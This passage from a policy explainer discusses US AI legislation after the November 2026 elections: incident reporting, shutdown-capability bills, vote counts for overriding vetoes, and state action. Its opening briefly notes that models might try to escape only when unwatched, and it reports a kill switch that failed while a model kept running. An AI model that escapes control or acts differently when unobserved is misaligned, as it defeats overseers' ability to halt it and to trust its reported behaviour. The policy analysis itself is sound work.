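The number of incidents is harder to deal with. Automated monitoring could sort them, and evaluators could check a sample. But according to the LessWrong post, a fall in reported escapes could mean that a model has stopped trying to escape or that it tries only when nobody is watching. So evaluators would need to run their own tests and read the raw records instead of relying on the company's count.

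A legal power to halt a model is useful only if there is a technical way to halt it. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced a bill in July that would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to shut them down. Regular drills would test whether those methods worked.

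A law could combine these designs. Evaluators inside a company could do the slow work during development, which would make a short waiting period before release more useful. Officials could then require approval only for open-weight models with severely dangerous abilities. The combination would demand more of both companies and officials than any single design, so Congress would probably have to limit it to a handful of developers.

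### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress meets in January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choices, though many of them may have cared more about electricity bills than about testing models.

A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need votes from at least four Republicans. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours strong regulation, thinks they could probably get them for an AI bill. The president's veto is a much bigger obstacle. Congress can override it with two-thirds of each chamber, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican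 representatives to join them.

Mr Trump has given little sign that he would sign a strong bill. He dismissed the warnings about AI as a "hoax" in September, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says his Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks and began work on incident reporting at its first meeting in October. The administration may therefore accept more reporting but still resist a power to stop releases.

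Republican sponsors matter for overcoming both a filibuster and a veto. Ms Maloy supports the SAFE AI Act, but Ms Trahan may have to proceed without Mr Obernolte. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the original bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats also disagree about who should handle the issue. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would reduce their powers.

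More radical bills are less likely to pass. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Mr Wiblin expects a ban to become the popular slogan after another shocking incident, and urges supporters of regulation to draft good laws before then. A law written in the days after a disaster might give officials broad powers with few of the limits in the FRONTIER Act.

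Congress could also attach smaller measures to bills that the president would find hard to reject, such as the annual defence bill. This isn't certain to work either. Mr Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode him. The main such measure Mr Wiblin suggests is more money for CAISI, which would let the centre test more models and keep better staff but would not give it a right of access.

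Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs could make officials explain why they delayed GPT-5.6, or ask companies for unpublished test results. A hearing cannot stop a launch, but a developer that expects to answer questions under oath has more reason to address a warning before releasing the model.

California may act sooner than Congress. Hashim and colleagues think legislation based on the November report could pass early in 2027. Mr Trump cannot veto a state law, though his administration could challenge it in court.
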